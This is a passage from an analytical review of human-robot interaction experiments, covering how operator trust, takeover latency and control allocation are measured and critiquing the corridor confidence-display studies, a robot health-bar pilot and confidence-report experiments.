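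How often operators switch modes and how well they allocate control can move in opposite directions. Yanco's team reports in Mittu and colleagues that, in the hallway experiments, participants who were familiar with robots switched less often than the others but allocated control better.

The share of time in each mode can also mislead. In another experiment on the same course, Yanco's team changed the interface so that participants were less aware of what was happening around the robot. Participants then used the autonomous mode more, and their control allocation improved. The team attributed this to the ideal strategy relying mostly on the autonomous mode, since the robot was unreliable for only about a third of a run. Operators can therefore improve their control allocation by using the autonomous mode more, whatever the robot is doing, without getting any better at noticing failures.

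Takeover delay can be timed from two starting points. Latency from the reliability drop starts when the robot becomes unreliable, which the experimenter knows exactly if the drop is scripted. This is the delay that matters for the task, but it includes time when an operator without a display has nothing to react to, because the robot may drive for 20 or 30 seconds before it reaches a box and makes its first mistake.

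Latency from the warning starts when the indicator drops, so it measures the operator's response without the indicator's own delay. If the indicator drops 40 seconds after the robot becomes unreliable and the operator takes over 5 seconds later, the 5-second latency from the warning looks excellent, but the latency from the reliability drop is 45 seconds. Operators without a display get no warning, so comparing them with operators who have a display requires measuring latency from the reliability drop.

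Both kinds of latency leave out operators who never take over. If a display leads a few hesitant operators to switch after a long wait, the average latency can rise even though the display helped, because those operators would otherwise have been left out of the average. Researchers who report latency therefore also need to report how many operators never switched.

### Questionnaires after a run

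Researchers usually measure trust by asking operators about it after a run. Participants in the hallway experiments filled in two trust questionnaires after each run, one by Muir and one by Jian and colleagues, and a separate workload questionnaire. Other researchers had already tested the trust questionnaires, and answering them after the run doesn't interrupt the driving.

A single score, however, cannot show whether trust fell and recovered during a run. Desai and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that such scores are also open to the primacy-recency effect, the tendency to remember the beginning and end of an experience better than the middle. If the robot fails early and then drives well for five minutes, the participant fills in the form with the good driving fresh in mind. The score may accurately reflect how they feel at that point but be a poor record of how they felt during the failures.

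Participants' answers to the questionnaire may also reflect their own actions rather than the robot's driving. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, ran a regression on an earlier hallway experiment and found that participants tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. A participant who had hit a few boxes while steering might therefore rate the robot lower.

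Asking during the run avoids the memory problem, but operators can't fill in a long questionnaire while driving. A single question may work nearly as well. *Sensitivity of trust scales in the face of errors* (2022) compared one question with two validated questionnaires in a simulated COVID-19 triage task and found them about equally sensitive to changes in trust. That result applies to situations with distinct breaks in trust. A wrong turn at a box is probably distinct enough if the operator sees it, but a gradual loss of sensor quality may not be.

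### Prompts every 25 seconds and the area under the trust curve

In several of the later hallway experiments, Yanco's team replaced the gauges that participants had been monitoring with a question about trust. Every 25 seconds, participants reported whether their trust in the robot had increased, decreased or stayed the same. The team plotted the answers over time and used the area under the trust curve (AUTC) as a single score for the whole run.

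At top speed, the robot covers three metres between prompts, slightly more than the 2.7 metres between boxes, so operators give about one answer per box. A full run of 61 metres takes at least eight and a half minutes and produces about 20 answers, of which six or seven fall in the unreliable third. These answers are enough to show trust falling and recovering, but not to time a change to within a few seconds. If an operator loses trust just after answering, the record won't show it until the next prompt.

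A simple way to compute such an area is to keep a running level that starts at zero, goes up by 1 for each "increased", and goes down by 1 for each "decreased". Since the prompts are evenly spaced, adding up the levels gives the area in units of 25 seconds. Here are two invented runs of eight prompts each, one in which the robot fails early and one in which it fails late.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Area |
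|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early failure: answer | Fell | Fell | Fell | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | |
| Early failure: level | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −21 |
| Late failure: answer | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Fell | Fell | Fell | |
| Late failure: level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −6 |

Yanco's lecture slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*, plot AUTC on an axis from 0 to 100. One way to convert the areas to that scale is to assign 0 to a run in which trust fell at every prompt and 100 to a run in which it rose at every prompt. With eight prompts, the areas for those runs are −36 and 36. A run with no change in trust then scores 50, the run with the late failure scores 42, and the one with the early failure scores 21.

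Both operators lost three steps of trust and finished at the same level, yet one score is half the other because the early loss lasts for more of the run. This is correct as a measure of how much an operator trusted the robot on average. However, AUTC computed in this way is biased towards showing that early failures damage trust more than late ones, even when the damage is identical. The two runs would score the same on a questionnaire about how the operators felt at the end. The shape of the curve is more informative than its area here, and a researcher interested in damage could compare the trust levels before and after each failure.

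The answers also give only the direction of a change in trust, not its size, so slight unease and complete disillusionment both subtract 1. Every operator's curve starts from the same point, whether they came in trusting the robot completely or hardly at all, so it can show whether trust is moving the right way but not whether the operator trusts the robot too much or too little for its actual reliability.

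Asking operators about trust every 25 seconds may change how they supervise a robot, because each question reminds them that the robot might be failing. An operator in a real search would get no such reminder. Comparing displays is still fair when every participant gets the same prompts, but the prompts may make all operators more watchful than they would otherwise be. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) avoids the fixed schedule by using a trust slider that participants could move whenever they liked.

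### Signs of trust in operators' behaviour

A robot that could detect when its operator was losing trust might respond, for example by explaining an error. *Speaking of Trust* (2021) points out that questionnaires come too late for this, because people fill them in after the interaction. That paper proposes measuring trust from people's speech instead, and Alzahrani (2025), in *Measuring Human’s Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction*, uses physiological signals and behaviour.

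Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2012), in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, looked for signs of changing trust in operators' mode switches, which the robot's software can record without asking the operator anything. They reanalysed the 2012 hallway experiment by Desai and Medvedev's team, using the runs in which the robot became unreliable early, in the middle or late. After each wrong turn, an audio message announced the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty. Their analysis calls this message a "warning", but it always came after the error, whereas a drop in a confidence indicator can come before one.

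They tested two measures: the time between the latest warning and the operator's next change of mode, and the number of warnings since the operator last changed mode. The time should be read together with the count because it restarts with every warning. If warnings come at 0, 30 and 60 seconds and the operator takes over at 64, the time from the latest warning is only 4 seconds, which looks like a quick reaction, but the count of three shows that the operator did not change mode after the first two warnings.

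Across the three kinds of run, only 39 of the 400 switches, or about 10%, followed a warning. The main analysis relies on those 39 switches, and it includes switches into autonomous mode as well as out of it. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, so readers can't tell whether a few people made most of the switches.

Within this small set, operators let more warnings go by before switching when the robot failed early in the run. They also took longest to react to the latest warning in early failures, which Kaniarasu and colleagues interpret as slowness to recognise a problem with a robot that people have only just started using. But the same paper cites another analysis of the experiment in which operators took twice as long to leave autonomous mode after reliability dropped in the middle of the run as after an early drop. The two results seem to conflict, but they may measure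 different things, since the time from the latest warning can be very different from the time since reliability dropped.

The team then compared both measures with the end-of-run trust questionnaire. Operators who let more warnings accumulate reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.40). They were also slower to respond to the latest warning (0.475) and spent more of the run in autonomous mode (0.42). The last result is odd because people who trusted the robot less used its autonomous mode more. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that operators facing repeated failures can't tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settle for the easier way of driving.

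A simpler explanation is that operators who stay in autonomous mode, the only mode with scripted errors, see more wrong turns, hear more warnings, and have more reason to distrust the robot by the end. On this reading, the number of warnings measures how many failures a person has experienced, and low trust is one result of those failures. The warning count could still be a useful signal to a robot, but it would not show when trust began to fall.

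The evidence for response time as a sign of trust is weaker. None of the significant correlations the paper lists links response time to the trust questionnaire. The evidence is indirect, since response time correlates with the number of warnings, which correlates with trust. The data suggest that operators who have heard many warnings become slow to respond, although one might expect distrust to make them take over quickly. It is unclear whether they have lost faith in the robot or may just have stopped listening to the messages.

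The questionnaire gives only one trust score per run, so the study can show that operators with more accumulated warnings tended to finish with lower trust, but not that trust fell at a particular switch. Showing such a drop would require trust reports collected during the run, such as the answers to the 25-second prompts.

*Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013) is a two-page follow-up to the work on detecting a loss of trust. It describes measures of alignment, meaning how closely an operator's trust follows the robot's performance in real time.

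Prompts that record only the direction of change in trust make alignment between trust and reliability hard to score. Suppose the robot becomes unreliable and stays that way for six prompts. An operator who answers "decreased" twice and then "same" four times may have reached the right level of trust by the second prompt, or may have stopped adjusting too soon. Counting only "decreased" as correct would give this operator two out of six, and would give a higher score to someone whose trust kept falling long after it had reached the right level. The prompts can still show whether trust moved in the right direction after reliability changed, and roughly how long it took to start moving.

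A researcher who infers trust from operators' switching between modes can't tell whether a confidence display changes their switching without changing their trust, because the same measurement stands for both. To test this, the researcher also needs operators to report their trust separately.

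## The corridor experiments with a confidence display

Munjal Desai, Holly Yanco, Aaron Steinfeld and their colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Carnegie Mellon University recorded operators' trust and mode switches on the hallway course. In 2012 they published an experiment on how operators without a confidence display reacted when the robot became unreliable. In 2013 they published a comparison of operators with and without a display.

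### The robot, the course and the pay

The robot was an ATRV-JR, a wheeled research robot made by iRobot, with laser rangefinders and cameras facing forwards and backwards. The course was in a hallway of a public building and was 18.3 metres long, with five boxes. People sometimes walked through it, so a researcher stayed with the robot to keep them out of its way. On each 61-metre run, the robot went back and forth along the hallway, making three U-turns. The team designed five paths with the same length, number of U-turns and number of crossings from one side of the hallway to the other.

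Because the robot passed the same boxes several times, the team put two sets of labels on them, white for the first half of a run and black for the second. They padded the words with extra characters so that participants couldn't recognise a label without reading it. The robot's barcodes were a cover story, because it couldn't read them consistently enough for a controlled experiment. Instead, the software tracked the robot's position and followed a stored path. The team warned participants that the robot might misread a barcode and asked them to check the direction it displayed, which made a scripted failure look like an ordinary sensor error.

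Participants had to choose between the autonomous and robot-assisted modes at the start of each run, and the team told them that neither choice carried a reward or a penalty. The top speed was the same in both modes. The screen showed the robot's intended direction as a blue line and the operator's input as a grey line. The autonomous mode never hit anything, so any collision happened while the operator was steering.

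Participants could earn up to $30 in gift cards: $10 guaranteed, $10 that depended on their average score over five runs, and $10 that depended on their average time. An average under 11 minutes 45 seconds earned the whole time bonus, and an average under 15 minutes earned half. The path takes about eight and a half minutes at top speed, so participants aiming for the whole bonus had just over three minutes per run for hesitation, corrections and time penalties. The seven-minute penalty for four wrong turns in one run used up more than two fifths of that extra time across all five runs. Missing one of the four simulated victims lost participants 10 points, half as many as a wrong turn, so they had a good reason to let the robot drive while they searched the walls.

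In the earlier set-up, participants also watched two gauges, for carbon dioxide and temperature, and pressed a button when a bar turned red. The readings were fake and were only there to keep people busy. In the display experiment, the 25-second trust prompts replaced the gauges, and Yanco's slides also list a camera-placement task.

### Four reliability schedules

Each participant practised on a half-length course, once in each mode, and then drove a full run in which the robot made no scripted mistakes. Four more runs followed, one under each reliability schedule: no drop, an early drop, a middle drop and a late drop. The order varied between participants so that practice and fatigue would not favour one schedule. Each drop lasted about a third of the path, roughly 20 metres or nearly three minutes at top speed. The robot drove correctly at the start of every run, even the one with the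 early drop.

When a drop came early in a run, the participant had therefore already supervised the robot through practice and at least one complete run without failures. This counts against an explanation that Kaniarasu and colleagues gave in 2012 for slow reactions to early failures, namely that people are slow to recognise a problem with a robot they have only just started using.

The design also makes comparisons between schedules much stronger than comparisons between driving with and without a display. Each participant drove under all four schedules, so the team could compare an early drop with a late one in the same people. Separate groups drove with and without the display, so any difference between the groups could come from who was in them.

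### The experiment without a display

Desai and colleagues made the driving hard enough that participants had to use the autonomous mode and monitor how well it was working. The drops in reliability affected participants' trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how they rated their own performance. So operators do react to a robot's failures when they have only the video, the labels and the robot's displayed direction to go on, and a confidence display has to improve on that.

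Participants took longer to switch back to autonomous mode after the robot recovered than to switch to manual control when it became unreliable. Some of that delay is sensible under the cost rule in the previous section.

In the team's regression on characteristics of the robot, the person and the scenario, trust was linked more closely to participants' own actions than to the robot's performance. This result is harder to interpret. It may have arisen because participants couldn't easily separate the two. The score penalised a wrong turn in either mode, and after each run the team told participants how much money that run would have earned, a single figure that combined the robot's mistakes with their own.

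Low trust could also be a cause of the operator's errors rather than a result. Someone who distrusts the robot steers more, and because the robot has only about ten centimetres to spare on either side as it passes a box, more steering probably means more collisions. A regression on ratings collected after the run can't distinguish between these explanations. An experimenter would have to change the operator's performance without changing the robot's, for example by making the steering less precise for some participants, and then see whether their trust in the autonomous mode fell.

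### Faces and symbols

For the 2013 experiment, Desai and colleagues added an indicator that showed the robot's confidence in its sensors and decisions. According to Yanco's slides, 12 people (six men and six women) drove without it and 16 (eight men and eight women) drove with it. The team gave eight of the 16 a semantic indicator, a face whose expression showed the robot's confidence. The other eight had a non-semantic indicator, an abstract symbol whose meaning they had to learn.

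In both forms, the best reading meant that the robot was working as intended, and the others meant medium or low confidence. The readings followed the reliability schedule, so they were never wrong. The display did not give a reason for a low reading, so participants could not tell whether the cause was a dirty sensor, a bad viewing angle or something else.

A face has an advantage for a busy operator, since nobody has to memorise that a frown is bad. But two groups of eight are too small to show whether this matters. In a simple comparison of their averages, the gap has to reach about 1.1 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another) to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The true difference would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment could easily have missed a modest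 advantage for faces, so the useful comparison is between all 16 people with a display and the 12 without.

### Early failures and the trust curve

Early drops in reliability lowered the real-time trust reports more than later drops did. This loss mostly did not show up in the questionnaires participants filled in after each run, and Desai and colleagues took this as evidence that end-of-run ratings are too insensitive. They also found that trust has inertia, meaning it lags behind changes in the robot's behaviour. In a later book chapter on the whole series of experiments, Yanco and her co-authors write that trust falls more immediately after an early drop and recovers less well during the rest of the run.

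Everyone drove under every schedule, so differences between people can't explain this result. The scoring can explain part of it, because an early loss of trust lowers the area under the trust curve (AUTC) more than an identical late loss, as the invented runs in the previous section showed. We would therefore expect a lower score after an early drop even if timing had no effect on how much trust people lost.

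This objection doesn't apply directly to the claim about recovery, which concerns the shape of the curve. However, the schedules allow only one fair test of that claim: comparing the first six trust prompts after an early drop ends with the first six after a middle drop ends. A late drop leaves little or no time for trust to recover, and a middle drop leaves roughly a third of the run, or six or seven prompts. If trust rises by fewer steps after the early drop, then early failures do impede recovery. By the finish, early-drop runs have had twice as long to recover, so a lower final trust level in those runs would be especially strong evidence.

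Yanco and her co-authors conclude that the first part of every interaction has to be stable, if necessary through a short, controlled session beforehand. Early drops did more damage to the trust scores than later ones, which supports caution about the start of a run. But all the participants had already had practice and a faultless full run, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that a warm-up session will protect an operator's trust.

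Lower trust affected behaviour less than one might expect. The team attributes this to the difficult course, which made people rely on the autonomous mode regardless of how much they trusted it.

### What changed with the display

The book chapter lists seven significant differences between the experiment with a confidence display and the one without. Participants with the display allocated control better, switched modes more often, made fewer wrong turns, hit fewer objects, finished sooner and rated their own performance higher. They also reported a higher workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure. The chapter gives the direction of each difference but not its size. With 12 people in one group and 16 in the other, a simple comparison of averages requires a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations for significance.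 Small effects pass that threshold only by luck, so the significant differences are probably overestimates.

Control allocation is "better" when it is closer to an ideal strategy, which on this course meant using the autonomous mode for most of the run and the robot-assisted mode during the unreliable third. An invented example shows two very different ways an operator can move closer to this ideal. In all three rows, the operator's score is the share of the run spent in the better mode.

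| | Autonomous mode while the robot is reliable | Autonomous mode while it is unreliable | Share of run in the better mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| More autonomy throughout | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| More takeovers during the drop | 50% | 20% | 60% |

Both changes raise the score by ten percentage points, but only the operator in the last row has responded to the failures. The operator in the middle row has let the robot make more wrong turns than before. In the real experiment, wrong turns fell while allocation improved. The autonomous mode ignores steering, so an operator has to leave it to correct the robot during a drop. Fewer wrong turns and better allocation together are therefore good evidence that people with a display spent less of the unreliable stretch in the autonomous mode, rather than simply using more autonomy everywhere.

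None of the seven differences is in takeover latency. Fewer wrong turns could mean that operators took over sooner after each drop, or that more of them took over. Operators could also have taken over at the same moment as before but stayed in the robot-assisted mode until the robot had recovered, instead of returning too early.

Yanco and her co-authors favour a simple explanation that fits the increase in switching: participants watched the indicator and changed modes when its reading changed. This strategy works well with a display that is never wrong, and it needs only two switches in a run with a drop, one out of the autonomous mode and one back. Any more switches would suggest that participants were trying out the autonomous mode during the drop or reacting to something other than the schedule. A total for the whole run doesn't distinguish the two necessary switches from the rest.

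The seven differences also aren't independent evidence. A participant who avoids a wrong turn saves time and has good reason to rate their own performance more highly. Most of the differences could have come from one real change in how people handled the unreliable stretch, or from one difference between the people in the two groups.

### Age and the choice of comparison group

The participants without a display had a mean age of 37.4 years (SD 16.3), and those with one had a mean age of 22.2 (SD 4.0). The 15-year gap is too large to attribute to chance in samples of this size (p < 0.01 in a standard test on the published figures). The two groups took part in separate experiments, and the team used the earlier one as the baseline, so participants were not randomly assigned to the groups.

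This matters because, in the same book chapter, Yanco and her co-authors report that older participants preferred particular modes and were less likely to switch out of them. They warn designers to expect poorer control allocation and performance from older operators, and they think that younger people manage workload better. Some older participants also told the team that the money mattered less to them. A younger group would therefore be expected to switch more, allocate control better and make fewer mistakes even without a display. These are most of the benefits that the team attributed to the display.

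The collision results are another reason for suspicion. A confidence reading doesn't help an operator steer round a box, and the autonomous mode never hits one. The display could have reduced collisions by leading people to steer less, since operators may leave the robot alone when they can see it is working well. Otherwise, the people with a display were better at steering, which is easy to believe of a group with an average age of 22. Comparing the number of collisions per minute of steering would distinguish these explanations. If that rate was the same in both groups, the display probably caused the reduction. If the younger group had a lower rate, the groups differed in driving skill from the start.

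In another experiment, the team made the driving task easier and compared the results with the same baseline. The table shows these results next to those for the display, along with a prediction, based on the team's remarks on age, for a younger group that had neither a display nor an easier task.

| Measure | With a display | With an easier task | Expected of a younger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control allocation | Better | Better | Better |
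| Mode switches | More | More | More |
| Wrong turns | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Collisions | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Finishing time | Shorter | Shorter | Probably shorter |
| Rating of own performance | Higher | Higher | Unclear |
| Workload | Higher | No reduction | Lower |
| Trust | No difference | No difference | Unclear |

Two quite different changes, each compared with the same baseline group, gave almost the same list of benefits. The team explains this by saying that both changes free or direct the operator's attention. That may be right, and an easier task should reduce collisions and wrong turns in any case. But the published effects would also point in the same directions if the baseline group happened to drive unusually badly, because almost any other group would then look better by comparison.

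Workload is the exception, because age should have lowered it in the display group, yet it was higher. The extra workload is therefore more likely than the better driving to be a real effect of the display, so the experiment gives stronger evidence for the display's drawback than for its benefits.

I don't think the age gap makes the benefits unbelievable.

A display whose confidence reading drops whenever the robot becomes unreliable gives operators the information they need, so at least some of them would probably use it. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the display. The size of the benefit is also specific to a display that is correct by design.

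### Whether the display raised trust

Yanco's slides list "no difference in trust" among the results of the display experiment. The book chapter also reports that trust did not rise despite the better performance, and Desai and colleagues concluded that feedback changes how people allocate control independently of trust. However, the team's project report to the US National Science Foundation, which funded the work, lists as a discovery that status feedback can improve trust in a robot but increases the operator's workload. Grantome, a database of research grants, has the same wording in its entries for the Carnegie Mellon and Massachusetts halves of the project, so the two entries are not independent evidence.

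For the hallway display, the finding of no difference is better supported. The slides and the chapter both discuss this experiment, and Yanco repeated the finding years after the project ended. The project report uses a single sentence to sum up work that led to 19 papers, and it doesn't identify the experiment. That sentence may refer to another study, or "improve" may mean that trust became more accurate rather than higher. Kaniarasu and colleagues, working on the same project, treated a close match between trust and performance as the ideal, and by that standard trust could improve without any change in its average.

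An invented run of eight prompts, scored as in the previous section, shows how this could happen. Suppose the robot is unreliable in the middle of the run. One operator answers "same" every time, so the trust level stays at 0 and the run scores 50 out of 100. Another operator's trust level goes 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, −1, 0, 1. It rises while the robot drives well, falls when the robot becomes unreliable and recovers afterwards. These levels add up to 0, so this run also scores 50. A display that made operators respond like the second one instead of the first would be a great success, but comparing average AUTC would show no difference in trust.

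The display may also have affected average trust despite the "no difference" result, which rules out only a very large change. Even if the two groups had identical averages, with samples of 12 and 16 the true difference could be as large as about 0.8 standard deviations in either direction. If AUTC scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, for instance, the display could have raised or lowered trust by as much as 12 points on the 100-point scale.

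The result seems inconsistent with the 2012 regression. If people base their trust in the robot mainly on their own actions, participants with a display should have trusted it more, because they drove better and rated themselves more highly. The team suggests that the display may have counteracted this by reporting problems, since at best it could show that the robot was working as intended. It also gave no explanation that could have helped people understand the robot. A participant who learned that the robot misreads labels at certain angles, for example, could have predicted its mistakes.

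### Showing feedback only during failures

In her slides, Yanco advises designers to show feedback only when the robot is failing, because of the higher workload. The robot was unreliable for about a fifth of the total distance over the five runs, so a display that appeared only during failures would have stayed blank for the other four fifths. Operators who don't have to keep checking a reassuring face can spend that time searching for victims.

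The experiment didn't test this advice, because the indicator was also on the screen while the robot was working well. The team suspects that the extra workload came from reading the indicator and from switching modes more often. Showing the indicator only during failures would remove much of the reading but none of the switches that a real failure requires. If most of the extra workload came from switching, operators would find this display nearly as tiring as the permanent one.

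A failure-only display could also make the return to autonomous mode harder. With a permanent display, an operator who has taken over can see the reading climb from low to medium and prepare to hand back control. With a failure-only display, the warning disappears when the robot recovers, and a busy person notices something vanishing less easily than something appearing. A short message that the robot has recovered would solve this with little downside, though it would be a small exception to Yanco's rule.

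The advice to show confidence only when the robot is failing looked safer than it is because the display was scripted. On the hallway course, a blank screen would always have meant that the robot was working. On a real robot, it could also mean that the detector had missed a failure or that the display software had crashed. A small, steady light showing that the detector is running would rule out a crash, but not a missed failure. Someone also has to decide when the robot counts as failing, and an operator who sees only readings below that threshold won't see the gradual decline that might have given them time to prepare.

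The advice is still a sensible starting point for a detector that rarely misses failures. Operators gain little from constant reassurance if the robot nearly always works, and the extra workload is one of the experiment's better-supported results. If the detector often misses failures, a blank screen may encourage operators to stop checking the labels. A permanent reading that shows doubt would then be safer, even though it takes more effort to watch.

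Yanco later returned to the relation between feedback, trust and workload with a student of the subject, Siddharth Agrawal.

 

Agrawal and Yanco's two-page conference paper *Feedback Methods in HRI* (2018) addressed how different feedback methods affect real-time trust and workload. To test the advice directly, an experimenter would randomly assign people of similar ages to no display, a permanent display or a failure-only display, and time both the takeover and the return to autonomous mode. This would require far more people than the corridor experiments had. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two displays requires about 64 people in each group.

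## Other experiments with live confidence and health displays

The two groups in the corridor experiment differed in age as well as in what they saw on the screen, and the display followed a script. Later studies of remote robots avoid one or both of these problems but have other weaknesses. None of the later studies that measured how operators divided control also reports how long takeovers took. The evidence on takeover speed comes from driving simulator studies.

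### A health bar on a simulated robot

Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Health Indicator*, put a coloured bar on a robot operator's screen, similar to the bars in online games that show how much damage a character can still take. It showed the team's earlier robot-health score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The bar was green above 0.7, amber between 0.5 and 0.7, and red below 0.5. The colours faded into each other so that small fluctuations near a threshold wouldn't make the bar flicker.

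Eight people drove a simulated Clearpath Husky through a mock disaster site with obstacles, uneven ground and places where the software added noise to the laser scanner. They could steer the robot with a joystick or let it follow waypoints. They also had to judge whether pairs of 3D objects on a second screen were the same, which stopped them from simply watching the robot. Each person drove once with the bar and once without it, in varying order, so there could be no age gap between the conditions like the one in the corridor experiment.

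The table shows how participants divided control. Ramesh's team counted the robot as unhealthy whenever its health was below 0.7, so "unhealthy" includes both amber and red. The figures in the third row are approximations calculated from the group averages in the other rows.

| | With the bar | Without the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the run in which the robot was unhealthy | 62% | 78% |
| Manual control while it was unhealthy | 65% | 45% |
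| Manual control while it was healthy | about 24% | about 21% |
| Manual control over the whole run | 49% | 40% |

With the bar, operators spent about 19 percentage points more of their time steering when the robot was unhealthy, but only about 3 points more when it was healthy. If the bar had merely made people more eager to steer, the two increases should have been similar. Assuming manual control is better for an unhealthy robot and autonomous mode is better for a healthy one, operators spent about 69% of the run in the better mode with the bar and 53% without it.

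However, this scoring uses the same number that the bar showed participants. Someone who switched to the joystick whenever the green faded would get a perfect score, even if the robot would have done well on its own. The result shows that people followed the bar, but not that the bar was right. Three of the eight participants thought the colours sometimes didn't match the robot's state. Ramesh and colleagues don't report how many times the robot got stuck or failed. The average run took about 175 seconds in both conditions, so the extra steering had no visible benefit.

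Amber also makes the scoring harder to interpret. One participant understood that red and green showed which mode was better but didn't know what to do about amber. A person who decided to take over only at red would have been following the bar sensibly, yet the analysis would count all their autonomous driving during amber as time with an unhealthy robot. Feng and colleagues propose a measure for mismatches of this kind:

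$$A = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\tau_h - \tau_r|}{\Delta\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau_h$ is the person's threshold, $\tau_r$ is the robot's, and $\Delta\tau$ is the range used to scale the difference. If an operator takes over at 0.5 and the software counts anything under 0.7 as unhealthy, the score is 0.8 when the range is 1. A designer could use the measure to check whether operators and software disagree about when trouble starts, which comparing total steering time can't show.

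The team also built a different arena for each condition, so the robot may have been unhealthy for less of the run with the bar because operators rescued it sooner or because that arena was easier. Operators can spot a blocked path on the camera more easily than laser noise, so an arena with more visible hazards could produce more takeovers with or without the bar. Using both arenas in both conditions would have separated these explanations.

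Eight people is also a very small sample. The paper lists a t-score of 2.36 for every comparison, but that is the significance cut-off for eight people, not a test result, so effect sizes have to be calculated from the p-values. For manual control of an unhealthy robot, the p-value of 0.02 implies an effect of about one standard deviation of the differences between each person's two runs. The 95% confidence interval for the 19-point increase is roughly 4 to 35 points, which includes both trivial and huge changes. The team made 13 comparisons, and if these were independent, there would be about an even chance of at least one looking significant by luck. It is also unclear whether manual control rose over the whole run, because the difference is described in the text as not significant but has a p-value of 0.00 in the results table.

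Accuracy on the object task fell significantly with the bar, from 95% to 90%. Participants also answered about three fewer questions, but that difference was not significant. Ramesh and colleagues had expected the bar to reduce the effort of watching the robot, and they suggest that it instead gave operators one more thing to look at. Participants also steered more with the bar, and steering takes attention, so accuracy might have fallen even if reading the bar took no effort. Ratings on the NASA Task Load Index barely differed (80.6 for mental demand with the bar and 80.0 without), whereas the corridor participants with a display had reported a higher workload. A sample of eight could easily miss such an increase.

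Most participants preferred having the health bar, and one said that without it they had to "actively use my brain" to notice when the robot needed help. They asked for a bar that caught their attention when health was low, such as by shaking, blinking or making a sound. The team also showed them three designs with different amounts of explanation. Six of the eight found that more explanation helped, or at least didn't hurt, when they wanted to understand why to switch, but four preferred the design with the least explanation for knowing when to switch. An operator in the middle of a task may want to know only that something is wrong, and learn the reasons later.

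The pilot did not time takeovers, so the extra steering could have come from earlier takeovers, more of them or longer ones.

### A report before the robot sets off

Conlon and colleagues gave operators a confidence report that stayed the same throughout the task. They recruited 155 people online, with an average age of 45, to guide a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long and 7 high. The map showed only the area around the robot and the places it had already been. The task ended in failure if the robot entered a crater. In autonomous mode only, debris pushed the robot onto a random neighbouring square. Participants could switch between autonomous and manual control or abort the task at any time.

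Some participants had a robot that planned its route well, and others had one that made half its moves at random. Separately, some saw informed reports, which the software computed by simulating the task, and others saw reports picked at random from the five grades. Everyone also did a set of tasks with no report. The random reports are the most useful part of the design because they help show whether people respond to accurate information or just to a confident sentence.

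Operators started each task with 5 points, which converted into a bonus. They lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting, and 0.1 for each manual move. Steering for 30 moves therefore used up 3 points and was worth it only if it cut the chance of failure by more than 60 percentage points. Steering for five moves around a crater used up half a point, so it had to cut that chance by only 10 percentage points. The best strategy was usually to take over for short stretches, but a single report about the whole route didn't show where those stretches were.

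Conlon and colleagues measured control allocation by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total. If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant makes 6, the score is 0.6. If the participant makes every move, the score is −1. Participants did significantly more of the driving when a report gave "bad" or "very bad" confidence than when it gave "good" or "very good". Across the informed and random reports combined, the team saw that participants tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate.

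This finding is a reason to interpret the health-bar result cautiously. If people also hand over or take back control in response to random reports, then a match between their driving and the display is weak evidence that they are making good decisions. The finding also suggests that a poor detector would do real harm, at least at first. A short online session can't show whether people would learn to ignore a useless report over weeks of work.

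Participants failed less often with informed reports than with none. The paper calls this effect moderate and reports a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale of association from 0 to 1. But the test statistic and number of tasks printed beside it give about 0.15, which is small. Whether the robot drove well had a larger effect, about 0.35 on the same scale. The very low p-values also overstate the evidence, because the tests treat every task as independent although each participant did several.

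Some of the avoided failures were aborted runs, not successes. Participants aborted more often when they saw a report, perhaps because they learned from a bad report that the task was hard. Aborting a run that is likely to fail can be sensible, and under this scoring it left participants 2 points better off than falling into a crater. But an abort isn't a takeover, and it doesn't help a search team that needs the robot to reach the other end of a building.

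The informed reports from half-random robots were probably too confident. As the paper describes them, the simulations behind a report followed the robot's intended policy, so they would have left out the random moves these robots actually made. This overconfidence would have weakened the apparent benefit of an honest report.

Trust rose slightly with informed reports, but not significantly (p = 0.06 for ratings of the robot's capability and 0.25 for ratings of its reliability, in one-sided tests for an increase). The test results imply a rise of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation or less. By comparison, both ratings rose by at least one standard deviation when the robot drove well. *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), which appears to describe the same online study, lists "increased trust" among the results in its abstract without mentioning that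 the increase was small and not statistically significant.

Israelsen and colleagues describe a related experiment in which participants could not take over control. The 255 participants, recruited online, looked at maps for the delivery vehicle that has to avoid a pursuer, and approved or cancelled each trip. They were penalized heavily for approving a trip that ended in capture and lightly for cancelling one. People who saw both the vehicle's expected outcome and the quality of its planning completed more deliveries on average than the other groups, and trusted the vehicle slightly more. This is decent evidence that people can use a confidence report to decide whether to start a trip, but it is harder for an operator to keep deciding during a run while doing other work.

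### Reports that change during the task

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a system that updates a robot's confidence report during a task. A report given only at the start goes out of date when conditions change, such as when a ceiling collapses. Every second, the software checks whether the robot is roughly where its simulation predicted, which takes about three milliseconds. If the robot's position differs enough from the prediction, the software simulates the rest of the task ten times and shows the operator a new confidence grade. In simulated tests, each full reassessment took 46 seconds on average.

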